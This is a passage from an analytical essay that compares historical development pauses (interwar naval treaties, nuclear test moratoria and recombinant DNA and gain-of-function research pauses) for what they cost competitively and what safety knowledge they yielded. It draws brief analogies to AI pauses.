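A weaker industry did not necessarily put Britain behind its rivals, since the United States and Japan had stopped as well. After the 1930 treaty, the American and British navies had the same number of capital ships. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* calculates that the American ships carried over 35% more heavy guns but only about 10% more firepower by weight of shell. Britain had accepted equality in 1922 and was already at its ceiling, so it had to wait while the others built up to theirs. It therefore lost much of its lead through the terms of the agreement.

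Historians disagree about how far British sea power declined. Miller's conclusions about the harm done by disarmament are similar to those of G. A. H. Gordon's *British Seapower and Procurement between the Wars* (1988), which examines how the navy obtained its ships and equipment. David Edgerton objects that Britain launched a million tons of naval ships between 1928 and 1941, more than any other country, and extensively refitted its older battleships. Miller replies that tonnage is little guide to what kind of ships they were or whether they were fit to defend an empire. He adds that private yards launched an average of 82,000 tons a year in the decade before the naval race with Germany, but less than 28,000 a year before rearmament began in earnest in 1937.

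John Ferris takes a position between them. He accepts that Britain lost its supremacy but dates the loss to the 1930s, when a fleet that had been the most modern in the world in 1920 became one of the oldest. He also argues that Britain rearmed effectively before the war. Maiolo (2014), in *Did the Royal Navy Decline between the Two World Wars?*, calls the decline a persistent myth and cites the Admiralty's efforts to hamper the rise of other navies.

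Edgerton and Miller disagree partly because Edgerton compares Britain with its rivals, while Miller compares British factories with what the country needed. The capability claim is about rivals, and there is little evidence that Britain's position against the other large navies in the agreement worsened from one holiday to the next. Countries with exemptions or outside the treaties did gain on Britain. France, Italy and Germany all laid down battleships between 1932 and 1936, when Britain could not. They started with much smaller fleets, so this reduced Britain's lead without ending it.

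### Fourteen inches against sixteen

Keeping to the limits put Britain at a more visible disadvantage after the holiday ended. The 1936 treaty set the maximum gun size at 14 inches, but the maximum would return to 16 inches if any country that had signed the Washington treaty failed to accept the lower limit by 1 April 1937. The National Library of New Zealand also reproduces this proviso.

Britain laid down King George V and Prince of Wales on 1 January 1937, the first day the treaties allowed, and had already chosen 14-inch guns for them. It had to choose early because, as Postan notes, a battleship's last turret had to be in place about twelve months before completion, with guns and mountings ready some months before that. Britain had one experienced turret maker and a growing backlog, so changing the design later would have been difficult.

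The United States had also planned 14-inch guns for its new North Carolina class. It started later, and after Japan rejected the limit, it switched to 16-inch guns in the summer of 1937, before laying down the first ship that October. Japan, by then free of all treaty limits, laid down Yamato in November. The ship displaced about 64,000 tons and carried the largest guns ever fitted to a battleship.

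| Class | Main guns | Weight of one shell | All guns firing once |
|---|---|---|---|
| King George V | ten 14-inch | 1,590 lb | 15,900 lb |
| North Carolina | nine 16-inch | 2,700 lb | 24,300 lb |
| Yamato | nine 18.1-inch | 3,220 lb | 28,980 lb |

The American ships could fire about 53% more weight than the British ones, and Yamato about 82% more. But the Americans had designed North Carolina's armour to resist 14-inch shells and did not thicken it when they changed the guns. The later ships also took longer to arrive. King George V entered service in December 1940, four months before North Carolina and a year before Yamato. In May 1941 both King George V and Prince of Wales fought the German battleship Bismarck, and neither met Yamato. Britain had accepted weaker ships to have them sooner, which was reasonable for a country that expected to fight Germany first. Even so, Prince of Wales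 went into action with new turrets that repeatedly broke down.

Britain did not hold to the limits for long. According to Papers Past, an Admiralty minister told parliament in March 1938 that plans were well advanced for ships of more than 35,000 tons, in case Britain needed them. In 1939 Britain laid down two larger battleships designed for 16-inch guns, but never finished them because of the war.

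### Firing at old battleships

The nearest naval equivalent to safety know-how is knowledge of how to keep a damaged ship afloat. Navies had learned much of this in battle. At the Dogger Bank in 1915, German shells hit the British battlecruiser Lion's armour below the waterline. The joints between the armour plates lacked support, so the frame behind the plates fractured and let in water.

During the holidays, navies learned from tests on ships they had to give up under the treaties, rather than from battle damage. The Japanese navy fired at the unfinished battleship Tosa in 1924. One shell fell short, travelled on underwater and burst through the hull below the armour. Japan developed shells designed to do this, and later gave Yamato armour that reached far below the waterline. Also in 1924, the Americans set off explosive charges against their unfinished battleship Washington, which stayed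 afloat until gunfire sank it. Research on protection thus continued in both countries, and in Japan it improved shells as well as armour.

Britain sank the old battleship Monarch in trials with bombs and shells in 1925. In 1931 it fired at Emperor of India, one of the ships it had to give up under the new London Treaty, and a shell that passed under the armour belt caused some of the worst damage. The King George V class had a deeper belt than Nelson and Rodney. Before these ships entered service, the navy tested their torpedo protection at full scale against a 1,000-pound charge. The navy kept learning how to protect battleships while battleship building stopped, although designers could not apply all of it to a new British battleship until 1937.

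But designers could learn only about the kinds of damage the trials reproduced. In December 1941 Japanese aircraft sank Prince of Wales off Malaya. The most destructive torpedo struck near the stern, outside the protection the navy had tested, and bent a propeller shaft. The shaft kept turning and tore open the seals around it, letting water pour into the ship. Tests on a stationary hulk with its engines off could not have revealed that weakness.

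## The nuclear test moratoria of 1958 to 1961 and since 1992

The nuclear powers first stopped testing in 1958, relying only on public statements, whereas battleship building had stopped under a treaty that set tonnages and dates. The pause ended when one of the powers decided to resume testing. A second pause began in the early 1990s and has lasted. Between the two, American engineers learned to explode bombs underground without releasing much radioactivity, and the government recorded how much escaped. The two moratoria therefore provide evidence on both rivals' gains and safety know-how.

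### A pause that nobody signed

The Soviet Union stopped testing first, announcing a unilateral halt at the end of March 1958. The announcement put the United States under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October while the two sides negotiated a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the date for talks but promised no moratorium, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985) by William Ogle, who led the test division at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory.

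Both countries hurried to test before the deadline. The United States exploded 13 devices in the last seven days of October, according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment. The Soviet Union had resumed testing in September and continued until 3 November. Neither country tested again for almost three years, although Eisenhower announced in December 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had made no such commitment, exploded its first bomb during the pause.

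On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it began two days later. It set off 45 explosions in 65 days, 14 of them larger than a megaton (the energy of a million tons of TNT). American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet designers had growing technical reasons to test, probably the most urgent being missile defence (Office of the Historian, *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate*, 1961). According to Time's *The Atom*, most military experts and scientists thought the Russians must have prepared for at least a year to test at such a pace. If so, they were preparing while their diplomats were negotiating in Geneva. Kennedy's scientific advisers had told him that August that secret Soviet tests during the pause were feasible, but that they had no evidence of any.

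### How ready the American laboratories were

The United States exploded its first device after the moratorium underground in Nevada on 15 September, two weeks after the Soviet series began. It could resume this quickly because most of the experienced test staff had stayed. Ogle explains that the laboratories kept them on under various guises, and that other programmes kept the Nevada site running. These included a nuclear rocket, research on detecting foreign tests, and a plan to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions.

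Diplomacy had held back the rest of the preparations. Officials feared that visible work in Nevada would make the United States appear to be negotiating in bad faith, so they limited how many people knew about it. At the end of August they had not yet authorised the drilling of new vertical holes, and the purchase of cable for the measuring instruments was still being planned. Ogle adds that money for test sites had gone into tunnels during the moratorium, although weapons development needed vertical holes. The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons, estimated in mid-August that perhaps four of the first tests could produce significant measurements. When the order to test came, the commission told the laboratories that meeting the date mattered more than the first test's measurements. By mid-September, newspapers archived on Papers Past had reported eleven Soviet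 tests and two American ones.

Testing in the atmosphere took much longer to restart. The armed forces had disbanded the task force that ran tests in the Pacific, and its test site was essentially gone. American aircraft did not begin dropping bombs near Christmas Island until April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. The high-altitude tests that followed went badly at first. One rocket broke up about a minute after launch, and another burned on its launch pad in July, contaminating the pad with plutonium. Some of this trouble came from faults in the rockets rather than from the moratorium.

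Ogle's editors attribute the difference between the two efforts to related projects, which had protected the people and equipment for underground testing but not those for atmospheric testing. Both branches belonged to the same country and stopped on the same day, so comparing them gives better evidence than comparing countries would. The result also agrees with the evidence from aircraft plants.

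### Whether the Soviet lead lasted

In the summer of 1961, American experts did not expect to gain much from new tests. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, and his colleague Carson Mark saw no strong military urgency to test. They thought more testing might double the yield per pound of the larger weapons, and they considered a neutron bomb unlikely. A panel advising Kennedy in August also found no urgent technical need to resume testing. John Foster, who directed the rival laboratory at Livermore, disagreed and wanted to test at once. When Kennedy asked what would happen if an American underground test led the Soviet Union to test in the atmosphere, Bradbury answered that the Soviets could overtake a country that tested only underground.

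Opinion in Washington was gloomier after the Soviet test series. Time reported that the United States still led in the quality, sophistication and number of its weapons, but that few people doubted its lead had been "badly cut". The magazine blamed both the moratorium and the new Soviet tests.

The American laboratories soon made up much of the difference in testing. By the usual counts, the Soviet Union carried out 59 tests in 1961 against 10 by the United States, but in 1962 the United States carried out 96 against 79. In terms of the carry-over model, much of the gap in testing had closed before the next restriction, the 1963 treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. The Soviet head start in 1961 also did not become a lasting lead in weapons generally. The Soviet Union kept an advantage in bombs of very high yield, but American planners saw little use for them. It overtook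 the United States in the number of warheads only in the late 1970s, mainly because it built so many.

Both countries had stopped testing, so the pause itself had not created this gap. The Soviet Union gained by preparing in secret for the end of the pause, while the United States limited its preparations for the sake of the talks. This danger arises only in coordinated pauses, not when one developer pauses alone.

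American leaders tried to prevent this from happening again. When the Senate considered the 1963 treaty, the Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted that the country stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly. The Air Force set aside aircraft for this, and laboratory staff took part in regular exercises. Support faded as a return to atmospheric testing began to look unlikely. In 1975 the Air Force withdrew, President Ford removed the word "promptly" from the commitment, and the programme effectively ended. Kennedy had foreseen the difficulty in 1962, when he said that leading scientists would not keep concentrating on an experiment that might never take place. Twelve years of funding delayed the loss of military expertise in running such tests, but by 1985, Ogle's editors wrote, that expertise no longer existed.

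### Safety experiments during the first moratorium

The pause gave weapons designers time to look again at old results, and they found reason to worry about the safety of some weapons. A nuclear bomb contains ordinary explosives, which an aircraft crash or a fire could set off. Designers wanted to be sure that such an accident would not cause a nuclear explosion, but they could not yet establish this by calculation, so they depended on nuclear tests. In June 1959 two Los Alamos scientists, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reported that several weapons already in service, or about to enter it, might not be safe in this sense.

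*Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) reports that the finding put four weapon systems in doubt, all of which had become operational in 1958. The military stopped production in some cases and severely restricted how its crews could handle the weapons. The obvious remedy was to redesign them, but the laboratory could not prove a new design without testing it. It proposed a series of small experiments that would examine the safety problem and stop well short of a nuclear explosion.

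Bradbury would not let his staff begin until he knew that the President understood and approved. Eisenhower agreed, on the understanding that the experiments were not weapon tests under the terms of the moratorium. Los Alamos carried out 35 of them between January 1960 and the summer of 1961, and Livermore carried out fewer in Nevada. Each Los Alamos experiment released less energy than half a pound of ordinary explosive. The government did not announce the experiments, and hardly anyone outside the laboratory noticed them until Eisenhower's science adviser mentioned them in a 1976 memoir.

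The most urgent questions had answers by April 1960, but only some of the weapons could be repaired at once. For one of them, the experiments pointed to a safer version that Los Alamos happened to have fully tested before the moratorium, so the military could modify the bombs already in service. This probably mattered in 1966, when an American bomber crashed near Palomares in Spain and the explosives in two of its four bombs went off, scattering plutonium but causing no nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a significant nuclear explosion was more than a thousand times as likely with the unmodified weapon. For another weapon, the laboratory could specify a safe design but could not confirm that it would work, so the weapon had to wait until tests resumed.

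Safety work therefore continued while development stopped, and designers learned things from it that they had not known when they were testing freely. They discovered the problem partly because the moratorium gave them a chance to study results that had puzzled them. A pause can evidently help people understand systems they have already built. The moratorium was less useful for certifying replacements, which still required testing.

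The episode is also rare evidence of how quickly skills disperse. When the problem appeared, less than a year into the moratorium, many of the testing experts at Los Alamos had already moved to other work. The laboratory quickly assembled a new team, and Thorn and Westervelt credit the experiments with restoring some of the ability it needed in September 1961. The loss was easy to reverse because the experts still worked at the laboratory.

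These accounts all come from one side of an argument. Thorn was deputy director of Los Alamos when he and Westervelt published, and both opposed giving up tests. The two works are also not independent, because Westervelt was one of the four editors of Ogle's book and its epilogue quotes Thorn at length. They are probably reliable about what the laboratories did, since the laboratories' own records could contradict a false account. Their conclusion that a nuclear power gets into serious trouble without tests deserves more caution, because the evidence in Thorn and Westervelt's own report shows that the pause exposed one serious danger and helped to reduce it.

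### Keeping underground explosions from leaking

To test a weapon underground, engineers place it at the bottom of a deep hole or the end of a tunnel and fill the opening behind it. The explosion vaporises rock and creates hot radioactive gas at very high pressure. If the gas escapes through the filling or through cracks in the ground, radioactivity reaches the air. Keeping the gas underground is called containment. It resembles AI containment more closely than anything in the battleship case does, because people deliberately activate something powerful while trying to keep it within limits.

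American engineers had little practice at containing underground nuclear explosions when the moratorium began. They had fully contained one for the first time in September 1957 and tried the method five more times the following year. The moratorium gave them almost three years to improve it, but Ogle's editors write that underground testing remained troublesome after 1961 because the laboratories had done little preparatory work on it. Three of the four largest leaks on record came in 1962, the first full year of renewed testing.

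The 1963 treaty gave the United States a stronger reason to improve containment, since it forbade any underground explosion that sent radioactive debris across a national border. Containment methods got better, though many tests still leaked within the Nevada site. On 18 December 1970, a test called Baneberry broke through to the surface and released 6.7 million curies of radioactivity, about 6% of what the explosion had produced.

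The government stopped testing for about six months. The review that followed led to much closer study of the ground around each test, and to a Containment Evaluation Panel whose members come from the laboratories and outside technical firms. They judge every test plan without regard to cost, and can express high confidence, adequate confidence or some doubt. Nobody has defined these grades as probabilities, and the Office of Technology Assessment points out that "adequate" could mean a risk of one in a hundred or one in a million.

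The same study adds up what reached the atmosphere from underground tests:

| Tests | Curies released |
|---|---|
| Des Moines, 1962 | 11,000,000 |
| Baneberry, 1970 | 6,700,000 |
| Platte and Eel, 1962 | 3,800,000 |
| 26 others, 1958–1970 | 3,800,000 |
| All tests, 1971–1988 | 54,000 |

The total after Baneberry is less than 0.3% of the total before 1971. A few terrible accidents do not explain the difference, because even the 26 lesser leaks of the earlier period averaged about 146,000 curies each, nearly three times the total that escaped in the following 18 years. Smaller bombs do not explain it either, because Baneberry had a yield of only about ten kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), far below the 150-kiloton limit that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1974.

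Accidental leaks made up little of the later total. Two-thirds of it came from a single test, Mighty Oak in 1986, after which staff deliberately vented a tunnel. Containment failed outright four times, including twice in 1971, the year testing restarted. Those two failures released about two-thirds of the radioactivity from all four. The review had evidently not solved every problem, and the engineers kept improving as they tested.

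The know-how seems to have come mostly from testing rather than from stopping. The Office of Technology Assessment states that engineers learned most of what they know about dangerous ground, including water, faults and clay, through experience. The Baneberry test illustrates how hard it would have been to learn this any other way. Investigators first blamed an undetected layer of groundwater that the explosion had turned to steam. According to *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of the same study, later analysis discredited that explanation and proposed that weak wet clay had failed to hold, a buried ridge of hard rock had reflected the blast, and a nearby fault had given the gas a path. The exact cause was still uncertain in 1989.

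But testing alone had not been enough either. The laboratories had tested underground for nine years before Baneberry, and the release was still the second largest on record. Afterwards, a group without responsibility for cost or schedule could now object to a plan before anyone carried it out. The long stop of 1958 to 1961 had produced little containment know-how because hardly anyone was working on the problem. The 1971 stop was far shorter, but it followed a failure that the engineers could study. It gave them time to deal with the problem, and they could not resume testing until they had.

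### The pause that began in the 1990s

The second moratorium also started with one country stopping alone. The Soviet Union had done the same earlier, pausing for about 18 months from August 1985 while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. When the Soviet Union resumed testing, the balance between them had not visibly changed. This unilateral pause did the Soviet Union little harm, probably because both arsenals were already large and well tested.

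The last Soviet test took place in October 1990. Britain last tested in 1991, the United States in September 1992, and France and China in 1996. That year governments opened for signature a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force. The American Senate rejected it in 1999 and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, but the main powers have generally behaved as if it were in force. The United States has accused Russia and China of conducting very small explosions, which are hard to detect from outside. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

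Early in this pause, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, meaning judgement that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. Designers they interviewed at the American laboratories described how long a newcomer needed to work beside experienced colleagues. They also noted that later nuclear programmes often took longer than the first one, even when they had information from it, which suggests that documents weren't enough. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that if tests stopped and the experienced designers retired without successors, the skill might disappear and a country would have to reinvent it.

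The best-known loss of this kind was in manufacturing. In the 1980s the United States made a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for the W76 submarine warhead, and then stopped. When it wanted more to refurbish the warheads, it could not make the material. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The problem cost $69 million and delayed the refurbishment by at least a year.

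Los Alamos later explained that the old process had worked because of an impurity in one ingredient, which modern cleaning removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect records of what they knew might have failed, though samples and continuous production would have helped. But the agency recovered the process, and its scientists now understand it better than the people who first used it. The ability to make Fogbank was lost because production stopped, which could have happened even if testing had continued, so the case is evidence about forgetting in general more than about the moratorium.

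In place of tests, the United States built a programme called stockpile stewardship. Staff take warheads apart every year to look for signs of ageing. They run experiments that stay below the threshold of a nuclear chain reaction, and they simulate nuclear explosions on supercomputers, checking the results against data from more than 1,000 past tests. A laser facility at Livermore that cost about $3.5 billion recreates some of the conditions inside a weapon. In December 2022, a fusion reaction there released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the target. Congress gave the National Nuclear Security Administration about $19 billion for its weapons programmes for 2024, although most of that paid for refurbishing warheads and rebuilding factories rather than for research.

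The directors of the weapons laboratories report to the government each year on whether they need a nuclear test to be confident in the stockpile, and so far they have not asked for one. Officials also say they understand the weapons better now than when they were testing them. That may be true of the physics, since simulation and measurement have improved enormously. But the officials' budgets depend on the programme, and the moratorium rules out the most important check on their claim, a nuclear test.

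Thorn's experience gives a reason for doubt. In 1985 he told a panel of the House Armed Services Committee that his laboratory had certified some weapons without testing them during the first moratorium, and that when testing resumed, some worked and others did not. He thought the worst part was that the designers had not recognised how much they didn't know. He also described a later weapon that everyone expected to work until a test, carried out after production had begun, showed that it would fail under certain conditions. But his warning applies most strongly to new designs. Stewardship mainly preserves designs that passed full tests before 1992, and its scientists have had three decades and far better tools. They cannot prove that they have avoided the same mistake, but they are in a much stronger position than the designers of 1960.

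A designer who joined an American weapons laboratory at 25 in 1992, the year of the last American test, was about 59 by 2026. Very soon nobody working at these laboratories will have tested a weapon they designed. Russia, Britain and France are losing the same experience because they stopped testing within a few years of the United States, so the loss has had little effect on the four countries' relative strength. China continued testing for almost four years after the United States stopped, but it has carried out only about 45 tests in all. It has since built up its arsenal to around 600 warheads, with no known return to full-scale testing.

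The pause came under strain in late October 2025, when President Trump announced that he had ordered American nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the tests would not include nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin then told his officials to draw up proposals on whether Russia should prepare for tests. Neither country had set off a nuclear explosion by the end of that year. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, has argued that China would gain the most if everyone resumed testing, because it has the fewest past tests to learn from.

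## Pauses in genetic engineering and dangerous-pathogen research, 1974 to 2025

In 1974 molecular biologists stopped some of their own experiments before anyone was harmed. Since then a city council, a group of influenza researchers and the American government have also imposed pauses. The first two pauses covered recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. The later three covered gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The disputed experiments in that field make dangerous viruses or bacteria more harmful or better at spreading. Most of the people who paused were competing for publications and grants, although companies soon joined the race to make human insulin.

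| Pause | Who stopped | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Researchers worldwide, at their colleagues' request | 7 months | Agreement on precautions at Asilomar |
| Cambridge, 1976–77 | Local laboratories, for higher-risk work only | 7 months | A city ordinance |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2012–13 | Influenza researchers worldwide, by choice | 12 months | The researchers' own decision, once several countries had rules |
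| American funding pause, 2014–17 | Projects with federal money | 38 months | A new review framework |
| American suspension, from May 2025 | Projects with federal money, for many more organisms | 17 months by October 2026 | Not yet over at that point |

### The moratorium that scientists asked for

In April 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg met a few colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. Their open letter, published in the journal Science on 26 July, asked researchers everywhere to pause some of this work until an international conference could assess the risks. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg's group wanted to stop experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library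 of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed to replace the ban with precautions that became stricter as the likely danger of an experiment rose, and to put off the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines based on this agreement. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, which required little more than ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, which required the equivalent of a military germ-warfare laboratory. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, counts the moratorium as two years because he dates its end from the guidelines.

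Related fields advanced quickly during the moratorium. Walter Gilbert and Allan Maxam at Harvard, and another team in Cambridge, England, found ways to sequence DNA about ten times faster. At MIT, Har Gobind Khorana's group built an artificial gene after nine years of work by 24 researchers. Stern does not claim that the moratorium caused these advances, and Khorana had started long before it. But laboratories returned to recombinant DNA with better tools than they had when they stopped, so the pause set them back less than its length suggests.

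The moratorium didn't put any laboratory behind its rivals, because all the laboratories stopped. Few people had mastered the techniques, which probably made cheating hard to hide. Commercial interest was still small, though Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium.

### Seven months in Cambridge

The next pause applied only to Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory there, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted to ban all recombinant DNA research in the city. The first public hearing took place on 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines. At the second, on 7 July, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the moratorium covered only P3 and P4 experiments, so lower-risk work could continue. The council extended it unanimously in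 September (Strike, in *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*), and it lasted until February 1977.

The council also asked a board of residents to study the question. Its members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician, and none had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months, heard both sides, and unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under adapted NIH guidelines, according to Cambridge Day. The council made their proposals law. The ordinance's requirements included that each institution write a manual of its procedures.

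Some researchers worked elsewhere during the ban. Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard professor, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York State because of the controversy, according to Gizmodo. Lydia Villa-Komaroff, who later made Harvard's insulin project succeed, also spent the ban there. She came back when it ended, and Maniatis returned to Harvard in the early 1980s. They could keep practising by moving because the ban applied only within the city.

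### Three routes to human insulin

Diabetics in the 1970s used insulin from cattle and pigs. Graulich's review of Stephen Hall's 1988 book *Invisible Frontiers* recalls that experts wrongly predicted a shortage. Three groups set out to make bacteria produce human insulin instead: Gilbert's laboratory at Harvard, two laboratories at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and a new company called Genentech. Stern, who draws on Hall's book, describes how the NIH guidelines affected each group.

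A UCSF team took the first step in early 1977 by putting the rat insulin gene into bacteria. It first did the experiment in January, using biological material that NIH's committee had approved but not yet certified. When the head of the laboratory learned of the breach, he halted the work, and the team repeated the experiment about two months later with certified material. The team did not mention the first attempt when it published its results. The journal Science revealed the breach about six months later, and Stern allows that it may have been an honest mistake.

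Harvard had just come out of the Cambridge ban and was behind UCSF at that point. Within about a year, Harvard's bacteria were producing rat insulin and UCSF's were not, which put Harvard ahead. The ban had therefore left no lasting gap when the next restriction affected both groups, so the carry-over factor was very low. Stern gives another reason for Harvard's slow start, a graduate student's failed attempt, so the ban may not have caused much of the original gap.

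The second restriction was more serious. Work with natural human genes required P4 containment, and most qualifying laboratories were military. Harvard's team got a month at Porton Down, a British military research centre, with money from the biotechnology company Biogen. UCSF's Alex Ullrich went to a site in France owned by the drug company Eli Lilly, where the rules were slightly looser. Both attempts failed. Harvard's material became contaminated during preparations for the trip, and the team noticed only after much of its month had gone. Ullrich's became contaminated on the way.

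Genentech avoided the problem by using a gene that chemists had built. The guidelines did not cover synthetic DNA, so the company needed only minimal precautions and could work in a rented warehouse in South San Francisco. It had practised on a simpler human hormone in 1977. On 24 August 1978, its scientists and their partners at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles got bacteria to make human insulin.

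The rules clearly delayed the universities, since neither team would otherwise have needed to travel with its material. It is less clear that the delay lost them the race. Stern thinks that success at Porton Down might have put Harvard roughly level with Genentech, but Genentech's process was much closer to commercial production. He puts more weight on the company's focus on one goal. University laboratories were also training students and trying to answer general questions in biology, for which a natural gene was more informative than an artificial one. Genentech would have gone bankrupt if its few projects had failed.

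The scientific gap closed soon after NIH relaxed its guidelines at the start of 1979, and by the end of that year the university laboratories had isolated and sequenced the natural human insulin gene. But Genentech kept its commercial lead. It signed an agreement with Eli Lilly, the main American seller of insulin, and their product made up more than 60% of American insulin sales when Stern was writing. Biogen tried again in 1981 with Novo, the second-largest insulin maker, with only partial success. Genentech also hired Ullrich and another of UCSF's best young researchers, although Ullrich had quarrelled with the head of his laboratory over credit and patents. A lead of a few months can therefore last if the leader uses it to sign the most valuable customer and hire its rivals' staff.

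The exemption for synthetic DNA also shows how a rule can redirect research. The guidelines classified experiments partly by the source of their DNA, so two groups pursuing the same product could face very different restrictions. A company that found the less restricted route had an advantage without breaking any rule.

### A 60-day halt that lasted a year

Research on recombinant DNA continued for decades without another general stop. The next major dispute began in 2011, when Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin reported making versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Virologists use ferrets because flu affects them much as it affects people.

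In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop work on H5N1 transmission for 60 days. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and to let governments and the public discuss it. The discussion took longer, and the halt lasted until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The researchers said that work should still not resume in countries whose governments had not yet decided on conditions for it. These included the United States, which published new rules in February.

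The halt covered new experiments but not existing results. Both groups published their disputed studies in mid-2012, after long arguments about whether to remove details. A group in Harbin, China, whose leader had joined the halt, published a related study in May 2013. Several capable laboratories were therefore still active when the work resumed, and there is no sign that any of them had used the year to get ahead. The main competitors had stopped together, as they had at Asilomar.

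### The American funding pause of 2014

The next pause was closer to a unilateral one. In 2014 as many as 75 staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to anthrax, one of several accidents in government laboratories that year, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. On 17 October the US government stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause had no set end date and would last until a review produced a new policy.

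According to HHS, the federal health department, it stopped work under contracts but could only ask researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. Kawaoka told NPR that he would start no new projects and would consult officials about experiments already under way (*U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research*, 2014). The pause did not cover testing of natural viruses unless researchers expected the testing to make the viruses more dangerous. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* also describes an exception for work urgently needed for public health or national security.

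When NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, its director, Francis Collins, said the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The other eleven could not restart immediately. Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research* reported that researchers had to resubmit their proposals and that some of the work was by then out of date. Kawaoka and Fouchier did not receive approval to resume disputed flu experiments until around the beginning of 2019.

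Together, the two pauses meant that a laboratory that relied on American money and had no exemption could do those experiments for only about 20 of the 85 months between January 2012 and early 2019. Yet the two groups that had started the controversy stayed in the field and were among the first to get approval. They may not be typical, since nobody seems to have published a count of researchers who left. Younger scientists had more reason to change subjects because they needed publications to get their first permanent jobs.

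It is also hard to say what laboratories elsewhere gained. The best-documented example is coronavirus research in Wuhan, China, which received American money through the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that NIH staff flagged planned experiments in 2016, and that a committee then decided the pause did not apply to them. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against such research, but it bases this account on released emails. In November 2017 the Wuhan scientists published coronavirus research that the same grant had partly funded. The United States was paying for work that critics thought it had paused, so this was not mainly a case of a rival getting ahead during an American pause. A proper test would compare what American and foreign laboratories published on the restricted topics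 before, during and after the pause.

### The suspension that began in 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research". Two days later NIH told researchers to look for such work in their own projects (*Implementation Update*, 2025). In June NIH ended support for such projects in certain foreign countries and suspended the rest, according to an NIH notice (2025).

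NIH staff disagreed about how many projects this meant. Staff at its infectious disease institute drew up a list, then removed projects they judged not to be dangerous. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, according to an NIH post reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. By July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, according to the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis and HIV research. Memoli had flagged 172 more. The 2014 pause had covered three kinds of virus and stopped 21 projects. The new suspension initially affected about twice as many and included research on tuberculosis, a bacterial disease that kills more than a million people a year.

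The order gave officials 120 days to replace the existing research rules, but they took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for research that would make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. An independent body must first review any project that might have such an outcome to make sure that it won't. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Extending the ban to privately funded research would require a new law, and purely computational work is generally exempt.

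The suspension stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the reviews. The policy sets the deadline for the guidance at 180 days in one passage and 120 in another, which would be January 2027 or November 2026. By then, some researchers will have waited about a year and a half to learn whether they may continue. It is too early to measure what foreign laboratories have gained, but the American government can only encourage other countries to stop.

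### Too harmful or too weak

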